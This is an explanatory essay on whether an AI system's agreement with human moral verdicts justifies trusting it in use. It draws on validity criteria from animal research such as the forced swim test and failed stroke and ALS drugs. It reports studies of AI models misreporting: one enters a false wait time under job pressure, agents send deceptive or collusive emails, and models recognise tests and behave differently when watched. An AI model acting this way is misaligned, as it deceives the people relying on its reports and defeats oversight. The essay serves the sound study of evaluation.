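# When Agreement with Human Judgement Justifies Trusting an AI System Beyond Its Tests

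## What is being inferred when an AI system is trusted because it agrees with people?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to act in line with the intentions, values or norms of humans, who may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. Those groups can want different things, so a narrower term helps. Aligned behaviour means acting as the people responsible for the system intend and would endorse. It includes what the system does as well as what it says is right.

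An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as intended. It might check whether a system drafting a contract slips in a clause its user never wanted, whereas a capability test might check whether the system can draft the contract at all. Some alignment evaluations are large, such as *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which covers 24 leading AI models, 904 scenarios and 37 behaviours. An AI system does the scoring, and human judges check it. Tests of moral judgement are often simpler. Researchers collect some cases, ask both people and the AI system for verdicts, and count the matches. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar find in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on such matches.

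Suppose an assistant built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, judges 3,000 everyday moral cases, such as a broken promise, a noisy party or an unpaid share of a restaurant bill. It gives the same verdict as a panel of people on 2,700 of them. Because of this result, a company puts the assistant in charge of purchasing, where it chooses suppliers, negotiates prices, places orders and pays invoices. The company has no evidence about how the assistant buys things, so it is relying on an inference from the 2,700 matching verdicts.

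The test in this example is close to real ones. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers tell them who was at fault.

### Measures of agreement

Agreement is the degree to which an AI system's judgements match those of people on the same cases. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, a percentage or a chance-corrected score, and the choice of measure matters.

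Correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the panel rates the wrongness of four acts as 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of ten, and the assistant rates them 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1 even though the two never give the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI grader that always scores 0.3 points too low but still reaches a correlation of 0.95. This is a problem when a decision depends on a cutoff. A purchasing assistant could rank suppliers' gifts in the right order, from a desk calendar to a paid holiday, and still accept some that it should refuse.

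Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which the assistant and the panel give the same verdict, so 2,700 matches out of 3,000 is 90%. But if the panel condemned only 60 of the 3,000 acts, an assistant that approved of everything would score 98%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of matches, and Pₑ is the share expected if each side gave its verdicts at random but condemned at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is agreement no better than chance. If the panel and the assistant each condemn 30% of the acts, Pₑ is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.32 / 0.42, or about 0.76. For the assistant that approves of everything, Pₒ and Pₑ are both 0.98, so kappa is zero.

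Kappa also has a problem when one verdict is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their bounds, explains that when violations are scarce, Pₑ approaches 1 and a few disagreements can reduce kappa to zero or below despite high raw agreement. One remedy is to report agreement on each verdict separately. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) give an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. The obstetricians agree on 85% of the traces overall (kappa 0.69), on 88% of the normal verdicts and on 80% of the abnormal ones. For purchasing, agreement on the condemned acts is probably the number to ask for, since fraud is rare and is what the company is worried about.

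### The inference in four steps

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluation is for prediction: to call a system fit for purpose is to predict that it will perform acceptably on future tasks. Written out, the company's prediction looks like this:

1. The assistant matches people on the sampled cases.
2. Therefore it judges as people do.
3. Therefore it will judge well on new cases.
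4. Therefore it will act well.

Only the match between the system's judgements and people's is observed, and even that is less stable than it seems. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the dilemmas the same but changed how they posed the task, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, the verdicts under different structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. An agreement score therefore describes how a system responds when asked in a particular way.

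An AI system that gives the same answers as people may not judge as they do, because there are many ways to arrive at the same answer. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the standard example of Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems. A 1904 study concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans could not count. His answers matched people's because he stopped tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

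A moral test can contain cues of this sort too. If the wrongdoers in the 3,000 cases tend to sound defensive, an assistant could do well by responding to tone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling the same conflict from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, against 7.5% for trivial edits to the text, and that narrators who added a line of self-justification often drew more blame for it. The verdicts therefore depend partly on how the story is narrated, and an invoice has no narrator to provide that cue. This doesn't prove that the systems judge differently from people, who are also swayed by how someone tells a story.

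This is why some researchers want evidence about reasons as well as verdicts. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a *Nature* paper by one of its philosophers, researchers at Google DeepMind and others argues that proof of moral competence would probably be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale. On this view, there is some reason to expect an assistant to keep agreeing with people if it weighs the same considerations they do, whereas one that relies on tone will agree only as long as tone and wrongdoing occur together.

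Even if the assistant really does judge as people do, it may still judge badly on new cases, because people may judge those cases badly too. Most people have decent instincts about broken promises, but far fewer have any view on whether a buyer may split one large order into two so that each stays below the limit for a manager's approval. An assistant that faithfully copied people would copy their blind spots. Systems can also fall behind people once the cases change. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* cites *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), in which several systems did worse than people on new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

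The last step in the inference is from judging to acting. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates three easily confused questions about someone who witnesses wrongdoing: "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?" A panel test normally covers only the first. Even an answer to "Do you report?" is only a statement of intention, which doesn't require the respondent to act.

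Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this gap using each model's own judgement as the standard. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus for waits below 30, and three jobs, including Dana's, depend on it. When OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, read about Dana in the third person, it consistently picked honest reporting as the right option. When the prompt cast the model as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Without the bonus and the threat to the jobs, the false entry was no longer the majority choice.

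It is less clear how often models act against their own verdicts. In 19% of the scenarios that Reblitz-Richardson kept for analysis, the model mostly took an option it had judged wrong, compared with 10% when the pressure was removed. The selection depended on the model's own actions, so 19% is not its general rate. On this measure, the margin of error for the excess reaches zero, although a finer measure, based on the probabilities the model assigns to each option, does show an excess. Three of the five models in the study showed no detectable gap. Two of the five started from the same underlying weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output, and only one of them had the gap, so the difference comes from later training. A table of verdicts would not show which models have the gap, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that it widens sharply once models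 work as autonomous agents.

### Tested range and distribution shift

The tested range is the kinds of cases, stakes, task lengths and surroundings that the test cases came from. For the assistant, this means giving one verdict at a time on everyday quarrels, in front of a panel, with nothing at stake. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used.

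Ordinary statistics work within the tested range. If the assistant made no serious error on 3,000 randomly drawn cases, one could be about 95% confident that its serious error rate on cases drawn the same way is below one in a thousand. That figure means very little outside the tested range. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows formally that two systems can produce identical results on every case in a test and differ arbitrarily elsewhere, so no analysis of the test results can tell them apart. The result shows that such pairs are possible but leaves open how often they occur in practice.

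Burden argues that widening the range of test cases to cover everything is impractical, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. Four features with ten values each give 10,000 combinations, already more than the 3,000 cases, and a fifth feature raises that to 100,000.

The purchasing job differs from the moral test in at least four ways. Most obviously, it involves new kinds of cases, such as kickbacks, conflicts of interest and exclusive contracts, which don't come up much in arguments between flatmates.

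The stakes and the assistant's power are also greater than in the test, where a verdict moved no money. The assistant now has a budget, a payment tool and perhaps a target for cutting costs. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour in use as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software around it (instructions, memory, tools) and C is the setting, including who oversees it. The paper gives the example of two medical assistants that share one model. One answers a question about a drug interaction straight away, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. A test of M alone can't distinguish the two, and the company tested little more than M.

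Moving to longer tasks is another shift. A moral case ends with a verdict, whereas purchasing goes on for months and each order changes the situation for the next. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a change at a single step may affect whole sequences of actions. Even rare errors also become likely over many orders. An assistant with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of error on each order has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 orders.

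The closest practical parallel to the purchasing example is *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), a study in which AI agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, buying stock, setting prices and emailing one another. The agents were told to run the business profitably and were neither encouraged nor forbidden to deceive. The researchers' classifier marked 12.6% of the 2,583 emails between agents as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening, and the odds of such an email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock. The study shows that the pressures of the job, which a set of one-off dilemmas leaves out, go together with worse conduct. It did not first measure how well these systems agree with people on moral cases, so it can't show that agreement fails to carry over.

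Finally, there may be no sign of an observer in real use. An ordinary supplier's invoice does not look like a test the way three thousand tidy dilemmas with a fixed answer format do. Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. If a system's behaviour depends on whether the setting resembles a test, good results describe only how it behaves when tested. Santos-Grueiro points out that this dependence could be strategic or could be fragility, as when a system has learned habits that fit test-like prompts, and that the test cannot distinguish the two.

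### Why animal research is a useful comparison

Medicine has relied on this kind of inference for much longer. An animal model is an experimental preparation in one species that researchers use to learn about a condition or treatment in another, usually humans. The patients are the target, meaning what researchers want to learn about from the test. Researchers judge animal models by their face, construct and predictive validity (roughly, outward resemblance, shared cause and track record), and they have decades of cases in which a model looked right and trials in patients then showed whether it was. AI has no comparable record yet. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and they find that systematic data on harm is limited for most risks. The comparison with medicine is imperfect because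 a company can deploy the same model it tested, whereas a mouse is never the patient. For an AI system, the stand-in is its behaviour under test and the target is its behaviour in use, so the relevant difference is between two situations instead of two species.

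## What do face, construct and predictive validity mean?

### Where the criteria come from

The three criteria grew out of research on depression, where an animal model is especially hard to judge because animals can't report how they feel. In 1969 the psychiatrists William McKinney and William Bunney argued that such a model was still possible. Much of their evidence came from monkeys, as van den Berg (2022) recounts in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*. In one study, the psychologist Harry Harlow's group separated four mother-infant pairs of rhesus monkeys for three weeks. Infants in these experiments first screeched and scampered about, then became inactive, much as small children do when a hospital stay separates them from their mothers.

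McKinney and Bunney set five requirements. The animal's symptoms should be analogous to the patient's, the changes in its behaviour should be observable and measurable, different observers should agree on what they see, treatments that help patients should help the animal, and the procedure should be reproducible. Later papers usually credit them with a different list of four: the same cause, biochemistry, symptoms and response to treatment. Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, found neither cause nor biochemistry among the original five. Three of the five concern the quality of the measurements, not what they mean, since observers can agree on how long a rat lies still without knowing why it does so.

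Willner (1984), in *The validity of animal models of depression*, objected that cause and biochemistry make poor entry requirements, since they are exactly what researchers are trying to find out. Willner instead judged 18 animal models by three sets of five conditions. An animal model has predictive validity to the extent that it meets these:

1. It correctly identifies treatments that relieve depression in patients.
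2. Those treatments are of pharmacologically diverse types, so the model does more than detect one family of drugs.
3. It makes no errors of omission, meaning that it does not miss treatments that work (false negatives).
4. It makes no errors of commission, meaning that it does not pick out treatments that fail (false positives).
5. Potency in the model correlates with potency in the clinic.

To check the last condition, Willner compared the drugs' ranking by dose in patients with their ranking in animals. Patients typically took 20 to 50 milligrams of tranylcypromine a day and 300 to 600 of trazodone, so an animal should also need less tranylcypromine than trazodone. This test is hard to run with antidepressants because most of the common ones work at 75 to 150 milligrams. Doses of antipsychotic drugs span a thousandfold range, which makes a correlation much easier to detect.

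Willner's criteria for face validity cover the timing of treatment as well as the appearance of the symptoms. As in patients, antidepressants should work only, or better, after repeated doses. The animal should share several features with depressed patients and have none that patients lack. The shared features should be specific to depression and occur together in some real group of patients. Construct validity requires that researchers can interpret both the animal's behaviour and the human symptom unambiguously, that the two are homologous (the same underlying thing), and that both evidence and theory connect the symptom to depression. Each kind of validity was worth up to three points, and no model earned more than five of the nine.

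Researchers still disagree about which kind of validity matters most. In *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders*, van der Staay, Arndt and Nordquist (2009) put construct validity first and give face validity little weight, because similar behaviour can serve different functions in different species. Others put predictive validity first, particularly in drug development.

Belzung and Lemoine thought that Willner's construct validity packed too much into one term, and that most authors who used it discussed only the part that suited their model. Their own scheme has five criteria, which follow an illness from its origins to its treatment:

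- Homological validity is the choice of a suitable species and strain. A worm is a poor choice for studying the shrinkage of a brain region in depression, but a better one for basic serotonin chemistry.
- Pathogenic validity means that the animal falls ill in a similar way to people, through events early in life (such as separation from the mother) and triggers in adulthood (such as stress).
- Mechanistic validity means that the same process, biological or cognitive, produces the symptoms.
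- Face validity covers both behaviour and biological markers. Function counts for more than form here, so a rodent's nest-building can stand in for a person's daily chores.
- Predictive validity means that the same triggers bring the condition on and the same treatments relieve it.

This separates how a condition arose from how it works, which is useful for AI. People learn right from wrong by growing up among other people, while a language model learns from text and further training. Both might still weigh the same considerations when judging a broken promise. In that case, the language model would have poor pathogenic validity but good mechanistic validity.

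### Two meanings of construct validity

Willner borrowed the term "construct validity" from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in a 1955 paper on psychological tests. In psychology, a construct is something researchers want to measure but can't observe directly, such as anxiety. An anxiety questionnaire has construct validity if its scores reflect anxiety and not, say, how well people read the questions. Because the scores can't be compared with a direct measurement of anxiety, Cronbach and Meehl proposed working out what a theory of anxiety implies, for example that scores should rise before surgery, and then testing whether they do.

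In animal research, "construct validity" usually means that the model and the condition share a cause. Van der Staay and colleagues describe it as the similarity between the mechanisms behind the behaviour in each. Some animal researchers also use Cronbach and Meehl's definition from psychology, which causes confusion. It is simplest to keep "construct validity" for shared cause and to call Cronbach and Meehl's idea "measurement validity".

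Either can hold without the other. Time spent lying still might be an excellent measure of how readily a rat saves energy, even if saving energy has nothing to do with what makes people depressed. Or a mouse could carry a gene that contributes to depression, but the researcher measures its mood with a useless test.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply measurement validity to AI evaluation. They distinguish a criterion, which one can measure directly, such as accuracy on questions from a particular algebra textbook, from a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, which one cannot. The further a claim is from what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. A high score on olympiad problems reasonably supports the claim that a system can do textbook algebra, but it is much weaker support for the claim that the system can reason about mathematics at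 an expert level.

The company could use the purchasing assistant's agreement score to claim that the assistant will match the panel about as often on more cases from the same source. This claim is about a criterion, and it is close to what the test measured. The claim that the assistant has sound moral judgement goes further, because it is about a construct. To support it, the company would need to know that the cases cover the subject (content validity), that the scores correlate with other measures of moral judgement (convergent validity), and that the scores don't just track something else, like reading skill (discriminant validity).

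The claim that the assistant will refuse kickbacks is again about a criterion, since an auditor can count kickbacks, but the company infers that claim only through the construct.

### The forced swim test

The forced swim test illustrates the criteria well because researchers have used it for almost fifty years and still argue about what it shows. In *Depression*, Porsolt, Le Pichon and Jalfre (1977) wanted an animal model that resembled depressive illness and responded selectively to effective antidepressants, so they were aiming for both face and predictive validity.

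The researcher puts a rat or mouse into a cylinder of water that it can't stand in or climb out of. The animal struggles, then floats, moving only enough to keep its head above the surface. A test usually lasts five or six minutes. Rats often have a 15-minute session the day before, and they stop struggling much sooner in the second session. Petković and Chaudhury (2022), in *Encore*, say an untreated rat floats for about two thirds of a five-minute test. If a drug shortens the floating, researchers count it as a possible antidepressant.

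Porsolt described the floating as a state of despair that sets in when the animal realises it can't escape. The idea resembled learned helplessness, a well-known theory of the time based on experiments in which dogs given inescapable electric shocks later put up with shocks they could have escaped. According to the Animals in Science Committee's *Advice on use of the forced swim test* (2023), the inference that a floating animal is in something like a depressed state apparently rests on the finding that antidepressants reduce floating. That is weak support, because two conditions can respond to the same drug without one being a model of the other. Aspirin, for example, relieves both headaches and sprained ankles.

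The test did well on known antidepressants. Willner listed positive results for several families of drugs, for electroconvulsive treatment and for depriving the animals of dream sleep. Potency in the test had a correlation of 0.58 with potency in the clinic, the only statistically significant correlation among the 18 models. The committee, which advises the UK government, found peer-reviewed reports of reduced floating for every class of licensed antidepressant. These reports probably make the test look somewhat better than it is, because negative results tend to go unpublished. *Evidence-based severity assessment of the forced swim test in the rat* accepts the evidence for predictive validity but warns about this publication bias.

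There were errors in both directions. Three drugs that Willner counted as effective, clomipramine, trazodone and salbutamol, did not reduce floating in rats. Clomipramine did reduce it in mice, possibly because rats break the drug down differently from mice and people. The false positives included stimulants, antihistamines and opiates. Stimulants make an animal move more whatever its mood, but one group of researchers found that a longer test could distinguish them from antidepressants. It is also not always clear what should count as a false positive. NC3Rs' *Position paper* (2024), from the UK's national centre for replacing and reducing animal experiments, notes that doctors have used stimulants to improve mood in elderly and dying patients, with some success.

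Drugs that work in a new way are a harder problem. Researchers had validated the test mostly on drugs that act on serotonin or noradrenaline, two of the brain's chemical messengers. Even within that group, the test needed adjusting. Petković and Chaudhury credit slight changes to Porsolt's procedure with making it sensitive to the serotonin drugs that now dominate treatment. Some newer treatments act on other messengers. Yamamoto, Hirakata and Toda (2026), in *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, describe ketamine, which acts on glutamate and works within hours, and zuranolone, which acts on GABA and won US approval for postnatal depression in 2023.

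Psychedelic drugs have given mixed results in the swim test. *Preclinical models for evaluating psychedelics in the treatment of major depressive disorder* finds inconsistent effects across drugs and suggests that the strain of animal, the timing and the animals' earlier experience of the test might explain them. *Next-Generation Psychedelic Drug Development*, however, describes the test's predictive validity as good and cites several groups that got positive results with psychedelics.

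The commercial record is poor. Petković and Chaudhury report that large drug companies put 109 compounds through the test and went on to try 31 of them in people. Seven of the 31 (about 23%) had antidepressant effects, and regulators approved none. But approval is a harsh standard, because candidates fail for many reasons, as the committee notes. The figures also don't show how the other 78 would have done in patients. If the test misses a good drug, the company will probably drop the drug, and nobody will learn of the mistake.

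Other researchers doubted that floating had anything to do with despair. They saw it as a sensible way to cope, since an animal that can't get out of the water saves energy and heat by keeping still. It also learns to do this sooner the second time. In one experiment that fits this reading, rats put back into water of the same temperature floated only if it was between 20 and 37°C, the range in which keeping still is likely to help.

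If floating meant giving up hope of escape, animals that could escape should float less. Willner found only one study that had tested this directly, and its animals floated the same amount whether or not they could get out. But in the escapable condition, someone lowered a ladder at the end of each three-minute trial, and the animals may never have noticed that they had a way out. The study is therefore weak evidence against either reading.

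The timing of the drugs' effects also counts against interpreting the animal's behaviour as despair. A dose within a day of the test is enough to change that behaviour, whereas patients usually wait weeks to feel better. NC3Rs partly answers this by pointing out that single doses of standard antidepressants change how healthy volunteers process emotions, so a quick response in a healthy rat may still be a useful sign. This supports using the test to find drugs, but it isn't evidence that the rat is depressed.

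The test has a mixed record by Willner's criteria. Willner saw "some small degree" of face validity and no established construct validity. Belzung and Lemoine rate its resemblance to depressed behaviour as moderate and its response to treatment as high, but find no mechanistic validity. Petković and Chaudhury call its construct validity very weak, and its predictive validity strong for classic antidepressants but weak for new ones. The NC3Rs says it has no face validity.

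### What regulators and defenders say about the test

Regulators have responded by separating two uses of the test. The Animals in Science Committee recommended that researchers stop using it as a model of depression, but thought it may be justifiable for screening possible antidepressants and for studying the biology of stress. The committee reasoned that screening requires only a consistent link between effective treatments and reduced floating, whether or not the animal is depressed. It called this a "black-box test", one that works without anyone knowing why, and concluded that it needs to be revalidated continually as new kinds of drug appear.

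In *Letter from Lord Sharpe of Epsom responding to the ASC forced swim test report*, the responsible minister, Sharpe (2024), accepted the report's recommendations and added the aim of eliminating the test. Australia's medical research council, NHMRC (2023), has also ruled out new projects that use the test as a model of human depression, a use NC3Rs calls "indefensible". Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, said in the parliamentary answer *Animal Experiments* that only three British licences still allowed the test by November 2025, down from nine, and that all three expire by 2028.

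Defenders of the test mostly argue for its remaining uses. The University of Bristol's *Forced swim test case study* presents forced swimming as a valid way to study how the brain adapts to stress. Meredith (2024), writing for Understanding Animal Research, a group that supports animal experiments, took the minister's letter to mean that the government accepts the test as an effective screen for antidepressants. This goes somewhat further than the committee, which wanted confirmation that the test works for drugs with new mechanisms.

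Both sides could agree with van der Staay and colleagues that researchers validate an interpretation of the data for a particular use, never the animal model itself. For example, floating time can be decent evidence about a new serotonin drug but poor evidence about a psychedelic.

### Two ways to apply the criteria to AI

Before applying these criteria to AI, one has to say what is standing in for what, because the questions differ. An AI system can stand in for human judges, as when a company asks the assistant whether a gift is acceptable because it can't convene a panel every time. Or a test can stand in for use, as when the company uses the assistant's behaviour on 3,000 test cases to predict how it will behave in purchasing.

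| Criterion | Forced swim test | AI system as a stand-in for human judges | Alignment evaluation as a stand-in for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does floating look like a symptom of depression? | Does the system give the verdicts that people give? | Do the test cases look like the work the system will do? |
| Construct validity (shared cause) | Does floating come from the same process as depression? | Does the system weigh the considerations that people weigh? | Does whatever produces good behaviour in the test also operate in use? |
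| Predictive validity | Do drugs that reduce floating help patients? | Does the match with people hold up on new cases? | Do systems that do well in the test behave well in use, and do those that do badly behave worse? |
| Measurement validity | Does floating time measure despair? | Does the agreement score measure moral judgement, or something else such as sensitivity to tone? | Does the score measure how the system behaves, or only how well it spots the approved answer? |

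The company in the purchasing example relies on both kinds of stand-in. It uses the first to infer human-like judgement from matching verdicts, and the second to infer the system's conduct from that judgement.

An agreement score is mainly evidence of face validity, because it measures an outward resemblance between the system's verdicts and people's. If the researchers kept the 3,000 cases hidden while they built and adjusted the assistant, the score also measures how well it predicts people's verdicts within the tested range. But to establish predictive validity in Willner's sense, someone has to compare results in the stand-in with results in the target.

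Willner's five conditions would roughly require an alignment evaluation to pass systems that later behave well, and to do so across different types of system, developers and training methods. It would also have to avoid failing well-behaved systems, avoid passing badly behaved ones, and rank systems by how well they later behave. The company should worry most about passing a badly behaved system. Checking any of these conditions requires systems whose behaviour in use has already been recorded, much as Porsolt's test needed drugs whose effects on patients doctors already knew.

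The condition about diverse types is easy to neglect. If all existing systems go wrong in similar ways, an evaluation could sort them correctly and still miss a system that goes wrong differently because of a new training method. The swim test had the same weakness with drugs that work in new ways. The committee's advice to revalidate continually seems to apply at least as well to AI, because training methods change faster than antidepressants do.

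### The same system, tested and deployed

Someone might object that the comparison fails on the most important point, because the company can deploy the same system it tested and doesn't have to generalize from one species to another.

Testing the same system that will be put to work is an advantage. Clomipramine helps patients but failed in rats, quite possibly because of how rats break it down. A system under test and the same system at work can't differ in this way, because their learned weights are identical. In Belzung and Lemoine's terms, the test automatically has homological validity. The company can also run the same test on thousands of exact copies, which would be hard to do in animal research. If most failures of animal models come from differences between species, AI tests could do much better than we would expect from the record of animal models.

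But a stand-in can differ from its target in more than species. Van der Staay and colleagues define an animal model to include predictions about the same species under different conditions, so animal researchers already treat a change of conditions as something to check. Conditions mattered in the swim test, where rats floated at some water temperatures and not at others. Identical weights guarantee the same response only to the same input, and an invoice with a budget behind it is a different input from a story about flatmates. The assistant might weigh fairness in the story and little but cost in the invoice.

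The deployed system also often differs slightly from the one tested. A company may test the bare model and then add instructions, memory and a payment tool, or the developer may update the weights a month later. This is closer to a change of strain than of species, but strain matters a good deal in the swim test, where some strains of mice respond to a wide range of antidepressants and others to very few. Similarly, Reblitz-Richardson found that only one of two models built from the same underlying weights acted against its own moral verdicts.

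Evaluation awareness is a further difficulty, specific to AI. A rat's experience of the cylinder changes how it behaves there the next day, but the rat doesn't know what the experiment is for, whereas a language model may have read about the test or similar ones. Using the same system does not remove this difficulty.

The objection also doesn't help when the AI system stands in for human judges, because the system isn't a person. It may differ from a person even more than a rat differs from a patient. Rats and people share an evolutionary history and, according to Petković and Chaudhury, have almost identical structures in the deeper parts of the brain that respond to stress. That gives some reason to expect similar behaviour to have similar causes. A language model shares no ancestry with people, but it has learned from an enormous amount of their writing. That may be a different kind of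 reason to expect similar causes, though how strong a reason is an open question.

Because the company tests the same system it will use, it can make the test more like the job. Researchers can't make a rat more human, but the company can give the assistant its real instructions and a copy of its payment tool, and have it work through last year's orders. The test would then differ from the job only in the ways that old orders differ from live ones, including any sign that the money isn't real.

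## Why did treatments that worked in animals fail in patients?

### Stroke

Stroke should suit animal research better than depression does, because researchers have less to interpret. According to *Promising Cerebral Blood Flow Enhancers in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, about 87% of strokes happen when a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain. Researchers can block a similar vessel in a rat, give the rat a drug and measure how much brain tissue dies, without having to interpret the rat's behaviour.

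*1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke* (O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues, 2006) reviewed about 3,500 papers from 1957 to 2003 to find every candidate treatment. Researchers had tested 912 of the 1,026 only in animals, 97 in both animals and patients, and 17 only in patients. In experiments that cut off the blood to one part of the brain, treated animals did better than untreated ones in 62% of results and worse in 4%.

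The drugs that doctors tried in patients were not clearly the ones that had worked best in animals. On average they reduced the area of dead tissue by 31%, against 24% for drugs never tried in patients, and the difference was not statistically significant. For 51% of the 114 drugs tried in patients, the first report of use in patients came before the first report of an experiment of this kind. Much of this history is therefore weak evidence about how well animal experiments predict results in patients, because doctors were not using those experiments to choose drugs.

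The results in patients were still poor. *Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* covers 46 late-stage trials of 34 treatments intended to protect the brain. In 43 of the trials the treatment made no significant difference, and in two it did worse than the control. The only positive trial was SAINT I, which tested the drug NXY-059.

NXY-059, which traps reactive molecules called free radicals that damage cells, was one of the best-tested candidate stroke drugs. In 1999, academic and industry researchers recommended what evidence a stroke drug should have before anyone tries it in patients. O'Collins and colleagues turned these recommendations into a ten-point score, with points for criteria including results from at least two laboratories, in at least two species, in both sexes, and in old or sick animals. NXY-059 scored ten. It beat the control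 in 24 of 29 comparisons and never did worse than it.

SAINT I enrolled 1,722 patients and found a small benefit. The odds of a less disabled outcome were 1.20 times as high with the drug (margin of error 1.01 to 1.42). *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) reports on SAINT II, a larger trial run to confirm that result. Its 3,306 patients were to receive the drug or a placebo within six hours of their first symptoms. Ninety days later, the two groups did not differ in disability. The odds ratio was 0.94, slightly in favor of the placebo (margin of error 0.83 to 1.06). In Willner's terms this was an error of commission, even though the drug had full marks for the breadth of its animal evidence.

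Part of the explanation is that the drug had worked less well in animals than it seemed to. *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* pooled nine publications, covering 408 animals, and found that the drug reduced the area of dead brain tissue by 43% on average. Only three of the nine publications reported assigning animals to the drug or the control at random. The reduction was 20% in studies that reported this and 53% in the others. Similarly, it was 25% in studies that concealed which animals would get the drug and 54% in those that didn't report doing so. A researcher who knows which animals will get the drug may unintentionally operate more gently on some rats than on others. The review also mentions a survey in which some researchers who believed they had randomised described the animals as "being chosen at random from the cage". This method isn't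 random, because slower rats are easier to catch.

Nine publications are too few to prove that bias caused the whole gap, since the better-run studies may have differed in other ways. The 20% reduction also still suggests that the drug had some effect. Bath, Gray and colleagues re-analysed the data animal by animal in *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke*, including four unpublished studies, and still found that the drug protected the brain, though they thought bias might have exaggerated the effect. The drug probably did help animals, though less than reported, but patients in SAINT II did not benefit.

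*Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* points out that free radicals may still matter in stroke despite this failure. The trial tested only one molecule, at one dose, at a certain time after the stroke and in a certain group of patients.

### Motor neurone disease

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. The standard animal model is a mouse with 23 copies of a faulty human gene, SOD1. The mouse becomes paralysed and dies at about 134 days old. By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that made these mice live longer, but only one drug, riluzole, had helped patients, extending their lives by perhaps two months.

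In *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*, Scott, Kranz and colleagues (2008) tried to reproduce the published successes so that they could compare new drugs with them. Over five years they tested more than 70 drugs in 18,000 mice, and none had a statistically significant effect on survival. They found that female mice live about four days longer than males, so they could detect fairly small differences, although that comparison pooled data from thousands of mice.

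They examined the records of 5,429 mice to find out where the earlier successes had come from. About 87% had died of the disease, at 134 days on average. Another 10% had died of other causes, such as infections or injection injuries, at about 100 days. A further 2.6% had fewer copies of the faulty gene and lived to about 195 days. Littermates also tended to die at similar ages, and one group of unusually long-lived mice all had the same father, so having a few of his offspring in the treated group would make almost any drug appear to work.

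Among mice that die of the disease, lifespans have a standard deviation of about ten days. If a researcher gives a useless drug to ten mice and compares them with ten untreated ones, a rough calculation from these figures suggests that the treated mice will live at least 5% longer on average in about 7% of such studies, by chance. If the researcher also counts mice that died of other causes or had fewer copies of the gene, the standard deviation nearly doubles and that share rises to about 22%. Scott and colleagues ran a similar simulation by drawing untreated mice from their records, labelling some "treatment" and others "control", and counting how often the two groups differed by more than 5%. They concluded that most of the published effects were probably noise.

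They then re-tested several of the drugs with a better design. Each group had at least 24 mice, half of them male, and each treated mouse normally had a littermate of the same sex in the control group. The researchers excluded mice that had too few copies of the gene or had died of something else. Most of the studies were blind, so the people handling the mice did not know which ones had received the drug.

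| Drug | Mice per group, earlier study | Gain in lifespan, earlier study | Mice per group, re-test | Gain in lifespan, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 24 and 28 | 49% | 40 | 1.9% |
| Creatine | 12 | 19.8% | 40 | 0.7% |
| Minocycline | 7 | 15.8% | 48 | −0.6% |
| Riluzole | 8 | 10.4% | 40 | 2.0% |

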